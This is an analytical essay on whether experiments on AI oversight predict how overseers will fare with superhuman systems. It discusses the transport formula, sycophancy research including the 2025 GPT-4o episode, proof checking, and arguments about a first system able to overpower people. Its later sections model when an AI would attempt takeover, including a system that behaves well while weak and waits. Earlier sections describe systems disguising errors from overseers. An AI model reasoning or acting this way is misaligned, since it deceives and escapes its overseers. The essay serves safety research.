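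To check an analogy between weak and superhuman systems, researchers need observations of both. They can describe how a weak debater misled a judge, but they have no examples of superhuman deception to compare it with.

Guala's account is more useful for deciding which objections to test. He describes experiments in which people chose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Some economists thought this inconsistency could not survive in real markets, so experimenters added two features of such markets, repeated choices and traders who profit from other people's inconsistencies. Either feature alone left some of the inconsistency, but the two together almost removed it. That result applies to markets with both features, which excludes the housing market, where most people trade once or twice in their lives. Similarly, researchers can test specific objections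 about a superhuman system, such as that it will be more persuasive or make errors that take longer to find, but they can't test the objection that it will simply be different.

Guala also describes how to avoid much of the problem by changing the target until it resembles the experiment. The designers of the American licence auctions did this by using the rules and software they had tested. An AI developer could do it by using a powerful system only for work that its overseers have shown they can check. The experimental results would then apply much more directly, but people would have to do without the work they most wanted a superhuman system to do.

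### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that researchers often list things that might stop a result from carrying over, but rarely state what would have to be true for it to do so. They set out such conditions mathematically. In their simplest example, researchers run a medical trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of a given age in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and average the results according to the number of New Yorkers in each group. Written as a formula, this is

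$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the age group. The star marks New York, and *do*(*x*) means that researchers impose the treatment instead of observing who chooses it. Every term on the right-hand side comes either from the trial or from a count of New Yorkers by age, so researchers don't need to run a trial in New York.

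In an oversight experiment, *z* could be the kind of error. Suppose a protocol catches 90 per cent of the errors that the overseer is able to check and 30 per cent of the rest. If 80 per cent of a system's errors are checkable, the protocol catches

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

or 78 per cent of them. Suppose a more capable system makes fewer simple mistakes, so that only 20 per cent of its errors are checkable. The protocol then catches

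$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

or 42 per cent. It is as good as before at finding each kind of error, but the mixture has changed. A researcher who reported only the overall rate of 78 per cent would have given no warning of this, while one who reported the two rates separately would have let others calculate the new figure.

Adjustments like this have worked at least once in economics. *Non est Disputandum de Generalizability?* (List, 2020) describes how Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer used the effects of training programmes in four places to predict the effect in another, after adjusting for differences between the places. List considers the result grounds for some optimism.

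### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the catch rate for each kind of error is the same in the experiment and in the target. Khosrowi doubts that researchers can usually defend such an assumption. Extra lessons might help pupils in one school system but harm those in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need help. Adjusting for the number of pupils who take extra lessons would not correct for that. A superhuman system might likewise be better at disguising errors that people can't check. If the catch rate for those errors fell from 30 to 10 per cent, the protocol would catch 26 per cent of all errors instead of 42.

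Researchers also have to sort errors by the right characteristic. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that nobody recorded age in the Los Angeles trial, so researchers sorted people by language skill, which is correlated with age but has no influence on the treatment. If New Yorkers differ only in learning languages earlier in life, adjusting for language skill would introduce a mistake where none existed.

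Oversight researchers might make a related mistake by sorting errors by program length, because length is easy to measure. Suppose half of the errors that today's models make in long programs are checkable, so the protocol catches 60 per cent of all errors in those programs. If only a tenth of a superhuman system's errors in equally long programs are checkable, the protocol would catch 36 per cent, but an adjustment for length would still predict 60 per cent.

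The formula also requires the mix of errors in the target system, which brings back the extrapolator's circle. To find out what share of a superhuman system's errors are beyond its overseers, researchers would have to find those errors. Without knowing that share, they could conclude only that the protocol would catch between 30 and 90 per cent of errors, even if both catch rates stayed the same.

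Errors of a kind that never occurred in the experiment are an even bigger problem, because there is no measured catch rate to put into the formula. Suppose that 20 per cent of the target's errors are checkable, 50 per cent are uncheckable but of a familiar kind, and 30 per cent are of a new kind. The first two groups contribute 18 and 15 percentage points to the overall catch rate. The new kind could contribute between 0 and 30 points, so the overall rate lies between 33 and 63 per cent. In practice, nobody would know what share of the errors were of a new kind, or whether any were.

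Good theory doesn't always reveal what has been left out. List recalls that the results of Heinrich Hertz's radio wave experiments turned out to depend on the size of his laboratory, although the electromagnetic theory that guided him gave no reason to expect this.

Pearl and Bareinboim propose drawing a diagram of causes and marking every mechanism that might differ between the system studied and the system the study is meant to predict. Leaving a mechanism unmarked is then an explicit assumption that it stays the same, which critics can challenge. In a diagram of human oversight of AI, researchers could reasonably leave people's reading speed unmarked, but they would have to mark how the system makes errors and whether it tries to hide them. If they marked every mechanism, no experimental result would carry over to the future system.

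### A chain of growing gaps

Researchers can observe part of the target by approaching it in steps. Burns and colleagues, whose small models supervised larger ones with partial success, suggest in a footnote that third-grade pupils (aged eight or nine) could label examples for a strong model. They compare the gap they want to study to the one between a third-grade supervisor and a twelfth-grade student.

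Children would make a better stand-in than a small language model in at least one respect, because their mistakes are human mistakes. The gap in ability would be large, and adults would know the right answers. Researchers could extend this by having eight-year-olds, fourteen-year-olds, undergraduates and specialists supervise the same model on the same tasks. Before testing each group after the first, they would write down a prediction based on the results from the younger or less expert groups. Comparing the predictions with the results would show how far such predictions tend to miss.

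A few correct predictions wouldn't justify much confidence in the next step. A method that fails 45 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of making five correct predictions in a row, so five successes don't rule out a failure rate that high. By the same standard, twenty successes in a row would lower the highest plausible failure rate to about 14 per cent. Both figures assume that all the steps are alike, and the step to a superhuman system may not be like the others, because it lies beyond the last step that anyone can test.

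The chain also varies only the overseer. An eight-year-old and a specialist would supervise the same model, which has read much writing by adults who could do the tasks. Burns and colleagues warn that nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models, and that these may have new inductive biases, or tendencies to learn one pattern rather than another when both fit the training data. Given the same children's labels, one model might learn which answers are true while another learns what a child would write. If a new design changed this tendency, a chain of successes with the old design could end without warning.

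Researchers could also vary the model by repeating the whole chain with each new generation. They would then have a record of how often predictions based on one design failed for the next. As with scaling laws, though, they could test the final prediction only by building the larger system.

### Looking back at sycophancy

Researchers can now check the results of some old experiments because the systems they were about have since been built. One subject of such experiments is sycophancy, which includes flattery and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites 2022 work by Ethan Perez and colleagues among the evidence that sycophancy tends to rise with model size.

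*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) then studied five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27 per cent.

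Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose, although they also preferred truthful replies. When the researchers selected replies, or trained the AI, more strongly to score well on a model of human preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

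In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, had together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

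| | Laboratory work, 2022–2023 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Training for approval can increase sycophancy, but some forms decreased | Sycophancy increased |
| Cause | People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them | User ratings probably contributed, along with other changes |
| Form | Giving up correct answers, repeating users' mistakes, biased feedback | Flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions |
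| Size and timing | No prediction | Obvious to OpenAI within three days |

The experiments succeeded in identifying a likely cause about 18 months in advance. They were less impressive at predicting the direction of the effect, because results that include both increases and decreases are hard to contradict. They also didn't show that changes that were harmless separately would cause the problem in combination.

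Later work narrows the proposed cause. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether people preferred agreement even when the user was wrong. They used three sets of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues had analysed. In that set, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

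The results also depended on who judged the replies. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators recruited from five countries for another project slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters probably resemble ChatGPT's users more closely than those annotators do, so whether an experiment predicted the April episode could have depended on the choice of raters.

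Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how the strength of training can matter too. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*<sup>*βr*</sup>, where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of training, or optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Sycophantic answers become more common if the average of *e*<sup>*βr*</sup> is higher for them than for honest corrections.

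Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic and the other half correct the user. Corrections always earn a reward of 1. Nine in ten sycophantic answers earn 0, but one in ten is charming enough to earn 5, so sycophantic answers earn 0.5 on average.

| Optimisation pressure (*β*) | Sycophantic answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 1 | 85% |

Weak training slightly reduces sycophancy because corrections get more reward on average, but strong training increases it because charming answers, rare at first, come to dominate. An experimenter who stopped at 0.1 would have wrongly predicted that stronger training also reduces sycophancy.

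OpenAI had a much closer stand-in than any of these studies did. Before the release, it gave the updated model to a small number of real users, so it was testing the right model in the right setting. The results looked good because users liked the model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reactions. Making the trial more like ordinary use would hardly have helped, because the trial measured how much users liked the model, which was the wrong measure when sycophancy could itself please them.

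OpenAI could still run a cleaner test by giving the 2023 questions to both the April model and the version it replaced. If the two models gave similar answers, the laboratory work could not have detected the fault, even though it had correctly identified the cause.

A single famous episode is a poor sample of how well laboratory warnings predict later faults. Suppose that laboratories warned of 20 faults in 2023, that five of these later appeared in widely used models, and that five other serious faults appeared without warning. The warnings would have been right a quarter of the time and would have covered half of the faults that appeared. Calculating such figures requires a list of all the warnings, including those about faults that never appeared.

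The model tested was also similar to the target. Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-4, and the target was a later model from the same company. Ordinary users could recognise that the later model was sycophantic. If a superhuman system successfully misled people, there might be no public episode to compare with the experiments.

### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, AI systems already do work that their overseers could not have done. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use proof-checking software, reported in November that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proofs a computer could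 check.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers, about 0.4 per cent, within a day. This isn't the model's error rate, because it leaves out any errors not found by then. Roughly 400 of the papers had no computer-checkable proof, so human readers or other AI systems have to find any errors in those.

Oversight experiments usually lack an answer key that doesn't depend on a person being more able than the system, but a proof checker such as Lean can provide one. Researchers could show mathematicians a manuscript without its computer-checkable version, let two models debate whether it is correct, and then compare the mathematicians' verdicts with the checker's result. They would have to include plausible manuscripts with proven errors, because otherwise a judge who approved everything would always be right.

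An experiment with professional mathematicians would be a good test of earlier stand-ins, because the mathematicians would face a real gap in ability without anyone having to hide information from them. Researchers could first run the same protocol with students judging university-level proofs, use the results to predict how the mathematicians would do, and publish the prediction before testing them.

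The gap may be smaller than the achievements suggest, because following a proof is easier than finding one. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Scott Aaronson reported that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Experts could therefore check a proof they hadn't been able to find, as the debate proposal requires. An experiment on such proofs would show little about work that experts can't follow even with help.

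The proof checker also makes mathematics unusual. Developers can reward a model for proofs that pass, so persuading a person does not increase its reward. No equivalent of Lean can establish whether an economic policy is wise or a company's strategy is honest, and in most other fields a model's reward depends at least partly on someone's approval. Results from mathematics may therefore come from a system with less practice at misleading people.

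Even in mathematics, a checker can test only part of what people want to know. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. A checker can't decide whether a theorem is worth proving or whether its explanation gives readers the right idea. Those judgements would make a better stand-in for oversight in other fields, but there is no set of correct answers to check them against.

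### Would the first overpowering system be different in kind?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that no series of earlier tests can remove the central danger. They divide the development of AI into the time before and the time after some system becomes able to overpower humanity. In their view, people can survive a failure and correct it only before that point. Engineers therefore have to test their methods before it, but the methods must work on the first attempt after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

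In the terms of the transport formula, no experiment has included the kind of case in which the system could win. Good behaviour in every other kind of case may be poor evidence about this one. Guala borrows the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a false hypothesis would very probably fail. A dishonest system that was waiting for a better opportunity would behave well while it was weak, just as an honest one would. If both were certain to behave well, no number of good results would change the odds between them.

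This can happen even if AI improves gradually. Suppose a system stands to gain *G* from a successful takeover and to lose *L* from a failed one, and that its chance of success is *p*. An attempt pays if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

If the gain is nine times the loss, the threshold is 10 per cent. Successive systems with chances of 2, 4, 6 and 8 per cent would all behave well, but the next one, with 12 per cent, would misbehave, even though its ability had grown only a little faster than before.

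In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, answered an earlier version of the argument. He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is partly about how much time there will be to learn. In 2018 Christiano had written that he expected gradual change, with the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Such growth would give researchers some years with very capable systems that couldn't yet overpower everyone, but studying those systems might not reveal how later ones would act.

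Some of what researchers learn before AI systems can overpower people should still be true afterward. For example, people's ability to find a planted flaw in a proof doesn't depend on whether the AI that wrote it could overpower them. If overseers miss most such flaws today, they will probably miss them later, so experiments can show that an oversight method is inadequate. It is much harder to show by experiment that a system that has behaved well will keep doing so when it no longer has to.

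If change is gradual, we can also hope for warnings. Systems with different goals would have different thresholds for making an attempt, and some would misjudge their chances. If thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, about five systems in a hundred would have made an attempt by the time the chance of success reached 5 per cent, and most of those attempts would fail. People could study the failures before a more capable system succeeded. But developers often run many copies of one model, which have the same training and probably similar goals. If the copies also judged their chances similarly, they would reach their threshold at about the same time, and people would lose much of the warning that variety might have given.
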